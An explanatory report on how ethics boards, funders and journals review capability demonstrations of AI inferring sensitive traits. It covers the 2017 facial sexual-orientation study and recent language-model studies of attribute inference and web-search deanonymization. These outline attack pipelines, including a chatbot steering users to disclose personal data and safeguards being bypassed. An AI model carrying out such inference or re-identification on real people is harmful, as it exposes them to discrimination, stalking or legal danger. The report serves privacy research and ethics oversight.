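# Ethics Review of Research Showing That AI Can Infer Sensitive Traits

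## Capability demonstrations and the bodies that review them

Some studies set out to show that an AI system can infer facts that people have not made public, such as their sexual orientation, politics, health, home city or name, from ordinary material like photographs and online posts. Researchers usually present these studies as warnings. Several bodies may review a study before it is published, including funders, ethics boards, conferences and journals, and each sees a different part of it.

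Suppose a researcher copies 300 public comments by one pseudonymous user of a discussion forum, pastes them into a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) and asks where the user lives, what the user earns and whether the user is ill. The user never states any of this outright. In one comment, though, the user complains that the incline, a hillside cable railway, has shut for repairs again. Several others mention night-shift pay on a hospital ward, and one describes taping over an arm sensor before a swim. The model's output is Pittsburgh, about $85,000 a year, and diabetes. The researcher repeats the test on a thousand more users and writes a paper on how often the model was right. Who would review this study, and when?

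### The terms, applied to the example

The study is a capability demonstration because its main result is that a model can do something that someone could use to harm people. An epidemiologist might run the same model over the same comments to estimate how common diabetes is among night workers. That study would put the users' privacy at risk in much the same way, but it would not be a capability demonstration, because its finding would be about diabetes and not the model.

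The model performed attribute inference on the comments, which means working out a trait a person has not stated from other data about them. It did not name anyone, but if the researcher had matched the ward, the shifts and the swimming to a staff profile on a hospital website, or to the same person's account on another site, that would have been re-identification. Re-identification means linking anonymous or pseudonymous data to a named person or to another account of the same person, and some papers call it deanonymization. Inference makes re-identification easier because few people share the same city, job and illness. Linking the data to a name also links every earlier guess to that person.

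A model with web access might also look up the answer instead of inferring it, for example by finding a post on another forum where the user had written "I'm diabetic". Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, contrast the model as an "inference engine" with the model as a "search engine". Their example of search is a chatbot's research tool that found the name of someone's cat, the kind of detail password-recovery questions ask for, in a comment buried in a web page's code. The distinction matters to a reviewer because the person at some point chose to write down the fact that the search found.

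Of the three guesses, only diabetes is clearly a sensitive trait, meaning one whose exposure can lead to discrimination, violence or legal danger. Income usually is not. The city is harder to classify because revealing it is harmless for most people but dangerous for someone who moved to escape a violent partner, and it may not be possible to tell from the comments whether the writer is in that situation.

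An inferred trait differs from a disclosed one in ways that affect the ethics. The user never stated it, and so never decided who should know. The user also can't take it back as one might delete a post, because the guess rests on dozens of remarks that look innocent one at a time. The guess may also be wrong. For example, a user who mentions wearing a medical sensor may be a healthy hospital employee taking part in a trial. Whether the guess is right or wrong, the user could lose a job or an insurance policy if an employer or insurer believes it, and may never learn that anyone made it.

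To report how often the model was right, researchers running a capability demonstration need the correct answers, which they get from a survey, users' profiles or people who label users' comments by hand. The study therefore has to assemble a file of true incomes and illnesses linked to accounts that anyone can look up, and that file may be more dangerous to the users than the model's guesses.

### Ethics boards and why they exist

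An ethics board is a committee, usually inside a university or hospital, that reads a research plan before the work begins and decides whether it may go ahead. It is called a research ethics committee in Britain and an institutional review board, or IRB, in the US.

The boards grew out of medicine. At Nuremberg in 1947, judges trying Nazi doctors for experiments on concentration camp prisoners set out conditions for permissible research, the first of which was voluntary consent. In the United States, the Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute spent 40 years studying untreated syphilis in Black men, 399 with the disease and 201 without. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) recounts that the researchers deceived the men about the study and did not give them the cure when one became available. The study prompted Congress to pass the National Research Act in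 1974, which required board approval for human-subjects research funded by the federal health department and created a commission to identify the principles behind such review.

The commission responded with the Belmont Report of 1979, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reproduces in full in *Read the Belmont Report*. Its three principles are respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, in practice by obtaining their informed consent, and protecting those who cannot. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives the benefits. All three principles developed around a doctor and a patient, or at least a researcher and a volunteer who meet. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body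 that studies data and AI, argues that this model fits AI research badly. The invented case supports this view, since the researcher and the forum user have no relationship.

Under the US rules in HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), an IRB must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and federally supported research that needs IRB approval cannot start without it. The chair or a single experienced member may review and approve lower-risk studies, but rejecting a study requires the full review procedure.

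Ethics boards review a narrower range of risks than their power would suggest. Drawing on workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions and on eight interviews, the Ada Lovelace Institute distinguishes three kinds of ethical risk. The first is harm to participants from the way researchers do the work, which boards review. The second is dishonest or unreliable science, which institutions mostly leave to peer reviewers. The third is the effect of the research on society, including misuse, which the institute found university boards usually do not assess. In the United States, the regulation's long-range effects clause also discourages boards from assessing such effects.

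A board would ask the Pittsburgh researcher how the comments would be stored and whether the users should consent. It would be less likely to ask what a stalker might do with the published method. If the researcher had tested the model on invented users, the board might not have reviewed the study at all. Teachers College, Columbia University, advises its researchers that AI use may not need IRB review if it involves neither people nor their data. The paper could still describe the same method, with the same potential for misuse.

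### Whom the Common Rule binds

American IRBs operate under the Common Rule (45 CFR 46, subpart A). According to HHS, 15 federal departments and agencies put the rule into their own regulations in 1991, and about 20 now follow it, including the Central Intelligence Agency. Regulators substantially revised it in 2017, and researchers have had to comply with the new version since January 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The rule works mainly through IRB review, informed consent and the fair selection of subjects.

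The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) applies to human-subjects research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, including research abroad. If the National Science Foundation funds the forum study, the rule applies, subject to its definitions and exemptions, which exclude much research on public data. If no federal agency funds or regulates the study, the rule generally does not apply, regardless of what the study does.

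The rule's requirement of a federal link leaves out many people who could run a capability demonstration. An AI company testing its own model with its own money is usually outside the rule. The rule expressly counts an investigator "whether professional or student", but a student's own project, done on a laptop without federal support, also lacks the federal link. A private individual with a chatbot subscription has no grant, no institution and no board to apply to.

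Some companies have set up review boards voluntarily. The Ada Lovelace Institute names Microsoft Research, Meta Research and Google Brain. The board members it spoke to in 2021 said their reviews were in some ways broader than a university's, because they considered effects on society and sometimes returned to a project as it progressed. But none of the boards had lay members or outside experts, some could only make recommendations, and the companies published little about how the boards made decisions. Outsiders cannot easily tell how such a board would treat a capability demonstration, particularly one that reflects badly on the company's own product.

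Every institution that does HHS-supported human-subjects research signs a Federalwide Assurance, a promise to follow the rules. The form used to include an optional box that US institutions could check to extend the Common Rule to all their non-exempt human-subjects research, whoever funded it. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees the system, set out its plan to remove the box in its *July Newsletter* (2025), and HHS announced in spring 2026 that the shorter form was in use. Universities can still apply the same standards to all their research through their own policies. According to *OHRP Updates the Federalwide Assurance (FWA)*, a guide from the research-ethics training provider CITI Program, OHRP will no longer oversee these voluntary extensions, and some state laws, such as Virginia's, relied on the box. An unfunded demonstration at an American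 university therefore gets a review if the university chooses to require one.

The rules may loosen further. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a possible revision of the Common Rule that would, among other things, widen the exemptions for certain low-risk research. The description does not make clear whether inferring attributes from public posts would count as low-risk.

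Britain has no single system of ethics review for all research. The Health Research Authority regulates the committees that review health research, but its guidance does not cover other academic fields. In those fields, universities run their own committees, and funders such as the Economic and Social Research Council set conditions for the work they fund.

### The path of a study

A study that goes through every stage meets the following checks. Many skip one or more of them.

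| Stage | Who looks | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | The funder's reviewers | Whether the question is worth the money and, in some schemes, whether the applicant has thought about effects on society |
| Ethics board | An IRB or research ethics committee | Whether the plan protects the people studied: consent, privacy, risk against benefit |
| Data collection | Mostly the researchers themselves | Whether they keep to the approved plan, data protection law and the website's terms |
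| Conference or journal | Peer reviewers and editors | Whether the result holds up, whether a board approved the work and, at some venues, what harm it could do |
| Release of code and data | Mostly the authors | Whether others can reproduce the result, and whether the files expose anyone or work as a ready-made tool |

Many journals and conferences will not accept human-subjects research without ethics review, even when the law does not require it. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which issues guidelines for scholarly publishers, recommends that authors state that they obtained ethics approval. A company or hobbyist may therefore need a board's approval to publish in a journal, but not to publish a blog post.

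The order of the review stages also matters. An ethics board rules on the forum study before anyone knows how accurately the model can infer illnesses, though the danger depends on that accuracy. The Common Rule requires continuing review, normally at least once a year, but unless the IRB decides otherwise, this requirement ends when only data analysis remains. In an inference study, the sensitive trait first appears during that analysis. Peer reviewers see the accuracy figure, but by then the researcher has collected the comments and built the answer file, and may have posted the paper online.

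Reviewers at any stage may also be seeing this kind of work for the first time. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 92% dealt with models memorizing their training data or with protecting users' chats from direct leaks. Less than 8% dealt with attribute inference, leaks through AI agents, or the gathering of scattered public facts.

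### Warning people without supplying the method

The researcher in the example wants forum users to know that their comments reveal private information about them, but presumably does not want to teach an abusive ex-partner how to find someone. These aims conflict in nearly every decision about what to publish.

If the paper reports only that "a model" guessed traits "with high accuracy", the forum's owners can doubt the finding and other scientists cannot test it. Scientific norms favour detail, and the Ada Lovelace Institute counts the publication of code and data among the safeguards against unsound research because others can then try to reproduce the finding. But the same material lets anyone repeat the experiment, including people who would misuse it. With a language model, the whole method may be one paragraph of instructions, so describing it can give readers most of what they need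 to use it.

The partial measures all have drawbacks. The author can publish the accuracy and withhold the instructions, but this weakens the evidence. Sharing the code only with approved researchers requires someone to approve them. Responsible disclosure, which means telling those able to reduce a danger before or at the same time as the public, works well for software flaws because a company can usually fix the flaw. Here, the forum could hide old comments but could not recall copies that others have made. The model's maker could train it to refuse such questions, but this would not remove its ability to answer them.

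The risk of publishing a capability demonstration depends on how much the paper adds to what people already know. If anyone with a chatbot could think of pasting in a stranger's comments, describing the method does little harm and the warning is worth having. If the result depends on a technique that few people would find, the harm may outweigh the value of the warning. Reviewers have to estimate how much the paper adds, and they can't do that from an application that covers only consent and data storage.

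## The 2017 study that inferred sexual orientation from photographs

In September 2017 The Economist reported that software could tell gay people from straight people by their faces. Two Stanford University researchers, Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang, conducted the study and presented it as a warning about privacy. The study had already passed an ethics board and peer review, and after protests the journal checked it again.

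### From Facebook Likes to faces

Kosinski, a psychologist and data scientist, had given a similar warning before. In 2013, with David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, he showed that a model could infer private traits from the pages volunteers had "liked" on Facebook. Liking the hip-hop group Wu-Tang Clan suggested that a man was straight, according to The New York Times' *Why Stanford Researchers Tried to Create a ‘Gaydar’ Machine* (2017), and liking curly fries suggested above-average intelligence. Likes were public by default until Facebook hid them within weeks of the paper's publication, and Kosinski credits the paper for the change.

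Michal Kosinski, who co-wrote the study, told a newspaper that he began studying faces because companies had started selling personality readings based on them and few people seemed worried. One Israeli start-up claimed it could identify likely terrorists from their faces. Kosinski wanted to test a trait that people have every right to keep private, and he considered atheism before choosing sexual orientation.

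The 2017 study's warning about faces was harder to act on than the earlier warning about Facebook Likes. A company can hide Likes by changing a setting, but few people would agree to cover their faces. Unlike the Facebook users, the people in the 2017 photographs had not volunteered to be studied.

### What the researchers did

Wang and Kosinski copied photographs from more than 75,000 profiles on a US dating website. They used the profiles to label anyone looking for a same-sex partner as gay and anyone looking for an opposite-sex partner as straight, and they left out bisexual people. They did not verify these labels, but argued that daters have little reason to lie about whom they want to meet.

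The researchers started with some 300,000 images and kept 35,326 that showed a single clear face. These belonged to 14,776 people, half of them gay and half straight. All were white; the researchers said they could not find enough gay people from other groups. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, checked gender and ethnicity against sample pictures, which used a photo of Kosinski as the example of a white man.

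The researchers then ran each cropped face through VGG-Face, a program that other developers had trained to recognize the same person in different pictures. It turns a face into a list of numbers. Wang and Kosinski used 500 numbers per face to fit a standard statistical classifier, which learned the combinations that were more common among the gay daters and gave each new face a probability of being gay. They divided the sample into 20 parts and tested the classifier on a part it had not learned from. For comparison, Mechanical Turk workers looked at pairs of photographs, one of a gay person and one of a straight person, and picked the one more likely to be straight.

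| Who judged, and from what | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Software, one photo per person | 81% | 71% |
| Software, five photos per person | 91% | 83% |
| Software, outline of the face only | over 70% | over 60% |
| Human judges | 61% | 54% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

Many news reports misread these figures. The 81% is a measure that statisticians call the area under the curve, or AUC. Suppose someone draws one gay man and one straight man at random from the test photographs and the software scores both. The AUC is the probability that the gay man gets the higher score:

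AUC = P(score of a random gay man > score of a random straight man)

The study's accuracy figure for men comes from a test on pairs in which exactly one person is gay, so it is not the share of men whom the software would classify correctly. To classify one man, the user must first choose a cut-off score above which the software calls him gay, and each cut-off produces different mistakes. Philip Cohen, a sociologist at the University of Maryland, told Inside Higher Ed, a news site covering universities, that few real situations guarantee that one of two people is gay. Kosinski and Wang accept the point about cut-offs in their *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in 2022, where they work through a group of 1,000 men in which 53 of the 100 highest-scoring men are straight.

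But the same note compares the 91% figure to the accuracy of mammograms, and a reader could easily conclude that the software diagnoses individuals. The software was also less accurate outside the original setting. When the researchers compared gay men's Facebook photographs with straight men's dating-site photographs, it ranked 74% of pairs correctly.

### The reviews before and after the protests

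Stanford's IRB approved the study, and the authors stated this on the cover page of their draft. They say more than a dozen experts in sexuality, psychology and AI read the manuscript before formal peer review. Months before news coverage of the study began, the researchers and Stanford representatives held a conference call with GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, two American LGBTQ advocacy groups. The groups say they warned against inflating the results and that the warning made no difference.

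The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which the American Psychological Association (APA) publishes, had already accepted the paper when The Economist wrote about it. Within days, GLAAD and the HRC denounced the study as "junk science", dozens of academics criticized it online, and Kosinski received death threats. One of the journal's editors, Shinobu Kitayama, then told The Outline that an ethical review was in progress and its findings would come in "some weeks" (*That study on artificially intelligent "gaydar" is now under ethical review*).

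The check took far less time than that, and the APA described it more modestly. Its spokesperson told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that the association had reviewed documents submitted by the researchers to substantiate the IRB's vetting. According to KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication*, the APA finished in mid-September and said it took the extra step because the photographs were sensitive. An APA representative also denied to The New York Times that the uproar had led to an "ethical review", and spoke of additional paperwork. Inside Higher Ed reported that the journal needed to settle copyright in the publicly available photographs and how Stanford's IRB had assessed the project.

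These accounts differ more over what to call the check than over what it covered. Together with its speed, they suggest a narrow check of whether the study's paperwork was in order. No account mentions the journal weighing what publication might do to gay people, asking the advocacy groups for evidence, or reopening the scientific questions that its peer reviewers had settled. An editor told Kosinski that the journal would go ahead, and the paper by Wang and Kosinski appeared in 2018 as *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans...*.

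Some observers saw even this limited check as a threat to academic freedom, because it followed public pressure on a paper the journal had already accepted. Kosinski said he was glad the APA had reconfirmed the study's ethical standing.

### Objection: nobody asked the people in the photographs

The daters had posted their pictures to find partners. In *Is this research ethical?*, a 2017 post on a blog by security researchers at Cambridge University, the author argued that people keep some privacy rights even in public photographs, and that the daters could reasonably object to this use even if nobody could recognize them. The author also wrote, wrongly, that the paper reported no ethical review, which a reader corrected in the comments. Another reader, who had advised an IRB member on privacy, wrote that the study's researchers could have collected photographs with informed consent and would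 probably have got better data.

Kosinski and Wang reply that they used publicly available data, and they did protect the daters' confidentiality. With the Stanford IRB's permission, they shared an anonymized dataset after removing some variables and adding slight random noise to others, such as age. These steps address the daters' exposure but not their permission. The author note responds to ten objections under headings that begin "This must be wrong", and all ten concern whether the finding is true.

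### Objection: the study endangers gay people

Ashland Johnson of the Human Rights Campaign called the paper "dangerously bad information" that people would probably take out of context. Inaccurate information of this kind can be dangerous because a wrong guess about someone's sexual orientation can also hurt them.

Critics also worried about how an accurate classifier could be used. *The study has been approved by the IRB* (2017), an essay by the data ethics research project PERVADE, describes how a government could add such a classifier to the automated face checks at Dubai's airport, in a country that imprisons people for consensual gay sex. The PERVADE team credits Kosinski with not releasing the classifier as an open tool. Cohen considered the topic legitimate for research but wanted the authors to declare in the paper that they would not help anyone identify people without consent.

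Wang and Kosinski shared their critics' fear of misuse but saw it as a reason to publish. They write that they spent much time considering the decision, and published because governments and companies were already using tools to read intimate traits from faces, and gay people and lawmakers could not respond to a danger they had not heard of. Kosinski asked whether you could "live with yourself if you knew it's possible" and had told nobody. They also maintain that the paper does not help anyone invade privacy, since it relies on standard software and public data.

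Wang and Kosinski's evidence that such tools were already in use is thinner than their argument needs. They cite press articles and patents on reading traits from faces, but name no government that had inferred sexual orientation this way. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), a case study from a university course on misleading uses of data, also identifies a weakness in their defence that they only combined available parts, since most inhumane technologies come about that way.

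The PERVADE team doubted that the warning was news to its audience because, in the team's view, queer people have always known that surveillance harms them most. Kosinski and Wang could answer that lawmakers tend to want a measured result rather than a general suspicion.

### Objection: the software read styling, not faces

Besides reporting accuracy, Wang and Kosinski noted that the composite gay male face had a narrower jaw and a longer nose, and the composite lesbian face a larger jaw. They wrote that these results gave "strong support" to the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that hormone exposure in the womb influences sexual orientation. They took the theory to predict differences in face shape as well.

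Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, who worked on AI at Google, and Todorov, a Princeton psychologist, offered a simpler explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions and found that straight women wore eyeshadow more often than lesbians did, that gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often than straight people, and that young straight men were more likely to have beards than young gay men. Using only the eyeshadow answers, they then guessed which woman in a pair was the lesbian, flipping a coin when the two gave the same answer, and were right 63% of the time. With six more questions, including ones about hair length, lipstick and working outdoors, they were right 70% of the time, compared with 71% for the face software on women.

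Camera angle could also explain the differences in face shape. A selfie taken from below enlarges the chin, shortens the nose and shrinks the forehead, and Wang and Kosinski found the same features in straight men. If straight men tend to hold the phone lower, a classifier that seemed to detect bone structure would be detecting camera angle.

Wang and Kosinski replied that the outline of the face alone predicted orientation better than chance, that VGG-Face had learned to use features that stay the same from one picture to the next, and that Facebook photographs gave comparable results. But camera angle also changes the apparent outline of a face, so the result for outlines doesn't rule out its influence. The Facebook comparison is weak because people choose their own pictures there too. In an earlier study described by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, people guessed men's orientation from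 Facebook photographs with 58% accuracy, which dropped to 52% when friends had posted the pictures.

The authors' strongest reply is that the explanation hardly matters for privacy. If styling gives people away, they are exposed, and many grooming choices are unconscious. This reply defends the privacy warning but gives up the results as evidence for the hormone theory. The explanation also affects who is in danger. The classifier was trained on photos of people who were openly looking for same-sex partners, and people who hide their orientation may not style themselves the same way. Nobody had tested the software on this group, which has the most to lose.

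GLAAD also objected to the sample. Its chief digital officer, Jim Halloran, said the software had found a pattern among a small group of out, white people on dating sites, and that the study amounted to a "description of beauty standards". Kosinski and Wang concede that the sample was limited but expect the result to extend to other ethnic groups, though the study did not show this. GLAAD and the HRC also wrongly said that the study had not gone through peer review.

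The comparison with human judges is also flawed because, as Calling Bullshit points out, the software was trained on thousands of labelled faces while the workers had no practice. The software may therefore have been better at combining ordinary clues, such as a baseball cap and sideburns, without detecting anything that people cannot. The case study also notes that the composite faces came from the 100 people the software rated most or least likely to be gay, which exaggerates the differences between typical gay and straight people.

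### What the replications changed

John Leuner, a master's student at the University of Pretoria, repeated the experiment with 20,910 photographs from dating websites, without restricting race or country. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2018) reports that the software ranked 68% of male pairs and 77% of female pairs correctly. The basic finding held up, but this time women were easier to classify than men, which suggests that the exact figures depend a good deal on the set of photographs.

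Leuner's other tests gave mixed results. He found no correlation between head pose and sexual orientation, which counts against the camera-angle explanation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues let him use photographs of themselves in which they varied their glasses, facial hair, makeup and pose, and these changes did not alter the software's predictions. But when he blurred the faces so heavily that little more than the main colours remained, a new model still scored 63% for men and 72% for women. Much of the signal therefore did not depend on the detailed shape of a face. Leuner left open how much came from face shape and how much from grooming and lifestyle. He also kept the data private and did not disclose which websites the photographs came from.

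The journal that published the original study later published a second test, Dawei Wang's *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022). Wang found that gay people on a dating website wore glasses more often than straight people, and that gay men uploaded brighter pictures than straight men. When Wang masked the photographs until only a thin border of background was left, the software still predicted sexual orientation significantly better than chance. Even three numbers, one for the brightness of each colour channel, carried some information about it.

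Kosinski and Wang list both studies as successful replications, which is fair for the claim that dating photographs reveal sexual orientation. But the software could also predict orientation from a border of background, which shows no facial features, so these results weaken the claim that it infers orientation from the face itself. The implications for privacy were worse than in 2017, because blurring or masking a picture does not reliably protect the person in it. Dawei Wang concluded that companies and governments should be responsible for protecting people.

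Kosinski has since put more weight on such cues. His later work applied the method to political orientation. In an interview with Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2021), he said that facial images contain many nonbiological factors, including self-presentation and image quality. If liberals started wearing cowboy hats, he said, the software would soon learn to ignore the hats. The author note, however, still defends a role for face shape.

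A more serious doubt concerns the original numbers. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who had criticized the study in a 2018 paper with two colleagues, published an anonymous reanalysis of the shared data in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (2024). The reanalysts shuffled the order of the records and reapplied the study's procedure for selecting photographs. Every AUC was below 0.57, compared with the published 0.81 and 0.71. They also could not reproduce the published number of gay men and lesbians in the sample, and reported that the shared files had changed between 2022 and 2023. Gelman wrote that the reanalysts seemed careful but that he had neither examined the raw data nor run the code, so their anonymous analysis can't settle the matter. Leuner's result does not depend on the disputed data because he used his own photographs.

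### What "approved by the IRB" had settled

In a Twitter exchange about whether the study was ethical, Kosinski cited the approval of Stanford's IRB. The university had not released the application, so outsiders could not know what the board had decided. The PERVADE team thought the board had probably concluded that analysing photographs the daters had already made public exposed them to no additional risk. That would be a reasonable conclusion about whether the research might harm its subjects. The board later permitted the sharing of anonymized data, a decision that concerned the same people and much the same risk.

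Peer reviewers, rather than the ethics board, were responsible for judging the scientific interpretation. They accepted a paper that claimed strong support for a theory of hormones, although the study did not measure hormones. The board's approval also did not mean that it had weighed the danger to gay people outside the sample, because the long-range effects clause steers boards away from considering that kind of harm. The PERVADE team argues that this omission matters more for machine learning than for older kinds of research. Psychologists usually study individuals to learn about a population, whereas a classifier applies a pattern from a population to individuals who were never in the study.

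The journal confirmed that the review board had approved the study but did not consider any issues beyond those the board had reviewed. That left the two authors to decide whether the study's warning was worth the danger to the people it could harm.

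## Demonstrations with language models, 2023 to 2026

Wang and Kosinski had to collect and label thousands of photographs before their software could guess anything. Researchers who use language models can skip most of that preparation, because a commercial model can guess a writer's traits, or even their name, from some text and a short instruction. Checking the guess is harder, because people who write under pseudonyms usually don't reveal who they are. Four studies from 2023 to 2026 each used a different method to find the true answers, and the method largely determined whose privacy the study put at risk.

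### Traits guessed from Reddit comments

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues, computer scientists at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, ran something close to a real version of the Pittsburgh example. They sampled 520 public profiles from an archive of Reddit, a discussion site whose users mostly write under pseudonyms. The profiles held 5,814 comments, posted from 2012 to early 2016 in communities where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. The researchers chose eight attributes, inspired by US census data: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, location and place of birth. The list did not include health, religion, politics or sexual orientation, so most correct guesses were less dangerous.

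To protect the data, the authors labeled the profiles themselves instead of using contract workers. They read each profile and recorded what they could infer, which took about 112 hours. They scored each label for certainty and dropped those they were unsure of, leaving 1,066. They could not check the labels with the users, so the study's accuracy figures measure how often a model agreed with careful human readers. If a user had lied about living in Houston, for example, both the model and the readers could have been wrong.

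GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship, did best of the nine models. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses did 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). In one example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. The researchers estimated that the models needed about 1/100 of the money and 1/240 of the time that human labellers did.

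Ordinary defences gave limited protection. When the team ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes place names, dates, employers and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Google's models refused 10.7% of the requests, often because a comment mentioned something like domestic violence. No other company's models refused more than 3%.

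The authors' ethics statement does not mention an ethics board. It describes precautions they chose themselves, such as replacing every comment shown in the paper with an invented one of similar content. They also tested whether a chatbot could steer a conversation so that users revealed personal information. They wrote that trying this on real people would have raised serious ethical concerns, so they used a second chatbot to play the users. The first chatbot guessed the users' traits correctly 59% of the time.

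Before publishing, the team told OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google about the work and reported an active discussion with them. It also gave the four companies access to all the data, including the labelled profiles it considered too personal to publish. The ethics statement mentions no warning to Reddit or its users.

The authors withheld that file but released their code, their prompts and 525 synthetic examples that people had checked. A reader could repeat the method on new people but could not look up the original 520. The authors argued that such profiling was already possible and that raising awareness was the necessary first step. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) later provided a larger, synthetic substitute for the private file.

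### Interviews that a company had already published

On December 4, 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released transcripts of 1,250 interviews that an AI system had conducted with professionals about how they use AI. The interviewees included 125 scientists, and the company had removed some identifying details. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University tested whether a language model with web search could still identify the scientists (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026).

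The AI interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent project from first idea to final output. Such a description can identify a person almost as well as a name, because few people study the same narrow problem in the same way, and many scientists publish their results.

Li had no list of names to check against. One model picked out the 24 transcripts that mentioned published work, and a second model searched for matching publications and rated its confidence in each match. Li then compared the transcripts and publications by hand, looking at methods, findings, dates and the make-up of the research teams.

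The model gave its top rating in seven cases, and Li accepted six of them. The seventh project seemed to be still under review, although the search had found closely related papers by an overlapping group of authors. The six accepted cases are a quarter of the 24 transcripts and about 5% of the 125. The search found publications, which do not always identify the interviewee. Some of the six were theses, which have one author and so do identify the interviewee, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

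Some interviewees had admitted doubts about their technical skills, criticized collaborators, or described uses of AI that a journal or employer might forbid, so they had reason to care whether colleagues could recognize them.

Li does not mention review by an ethics board. Whether a US board would have had to review the work depends on how the Common Rule classifies research on published transcripts. In the ethics section, Li instead follows the practice of computer security and weighs the harm of describing an attack against the benefit of alerting people to it.

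Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release, attached a few of the matches, and asked the company to take down the dataset or at least hide it, inform the participants, and seek their consent again. Anthropic staff replied that the participants had consented to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that the company had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. The staff called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic then changed the dataset's description to clarify what the consent covered. It had taken no other action by January 8, 2026.

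Anthropic's reply answers whether it had permission to publish, but is weaker on what participants understood. The interview script for the general workforce, a separate group from the scientists, included the assurance that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic has not disclosed the full consent process, so outsiders cannot tell whether the scientists received the same assurance. The advice to leave out identifying information also depended on scientists recognizing that a project description could identify them, even while an interviewer was asking for one.

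Li does not report contacting the people behind the six transcripts. Li withheld their identities, the prompts, the code and details of how the method got around the models' safeguards, but the transcripts stayed online.

### Accounts whose owners had named themselves

A month later, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used the same transcripts for a small part of *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Most of the authors worked at ETH Zurich, and one worked at Anthropic. They wanted to measure re-identification without exposing anyone who relied on a pseudonym.

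The researchers' main group was 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, whose public biographies linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarized each user's posts, removed names, links and handles, and gave the result to a language model that could search the web. They checked the model's answers against the LinkedIn links.

The model named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no name for the rest. Two measures describe this result:

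precision = correct names / all names given = 226 / (226 + 25) ≈ 90%

recall = correct names / all people tested = 226 / 338 ≈ 67%

Precision matters most to someone deciding whether to act on a name, while recall matters most for estimating how many people in a population are exposed. The cost was $1 to $4 per person.

Lermen and colleagues say these users are much easier to identify than most people who write under pseudonyms. Someone who links to a LinkedIn page has little reason to be careful in comments, so the 67% figure is probably too high for people who are trying to hide their identity.

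For larger tests, the researchers split single Reddit accounts in two and had the software find the matching halves, so a correct match only linked two parts of the same account. When the halves came from different film communities, the method matched 2.8% of users at 99% precision. Recall at 90% precision rose from 3% for people who mentioned one film in both halves to 48% for those who mentioned ten or more. When the halves came from periods at least a year apart, the method matched about a third of users at 99% precision. A version of an older technique, which had once linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, matched almost no users.

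Most of these tests gave every person a counterpart to find. A real attacker would search for many people who have no second account, and every name the software offered for them would be wrong. Lermen and colleagues express the effect in a formula, which in simpler letters is:

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a counterpart. R is the share of those people whom the software matches correctly, and W is the share it matches wrongly. F is the share of people without a counterpart for whom it offers a match anyway. If R is 50%, W is 2% and F is 5%, precision is 96% when everyone has a counterpart and about 52% when one person in ten does.

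The researchers report that recall would stay at about 9% with 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a counterpart. At that rarity, 90% precision allows roughly one false match per million people without a counterpart. The researchers tested only 5,000 such people, and finding no false matches among them cannot establish a rate that low.

The interview transcripts were the exception to the researchers' rule against testing on people who were really anonymous. The model tried to identify 33 scientists and gave 11 names. After checking by hand, the researchers judged nine correct, though they could not be sure of the true number. They defend the test by noting that an earlier paper had made a similar attempt, and they published no names. But if all nine matches are right, they include at least three interviewees whom Li had not traced, so the precedent does not cover everything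 the researchers did.

ETH Zurich's Ethics Review Board approved the study. The authors report this in one sentence and do not say what the board considered or whether it treated the interviewees differently from the users who had named themselves.

The ethics section doesn't mention warning any company or website in advance. The authors present publication as the warning to users, platforms and AI companies, and argue for publishing while the attack still takes some skill. They doubt that AI companies could block the attack, since each step looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking. They suggest that websites limit bulk downloads of users' posts.

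Lermen and colleagues withheld the web-searching agent and its exact prompts, the matching code, and the processed data. But they described the stages of the matching method and named the commercial models they used, so having the withheld material would mainly save time for someone copying the method.

### Confidential peer reviews

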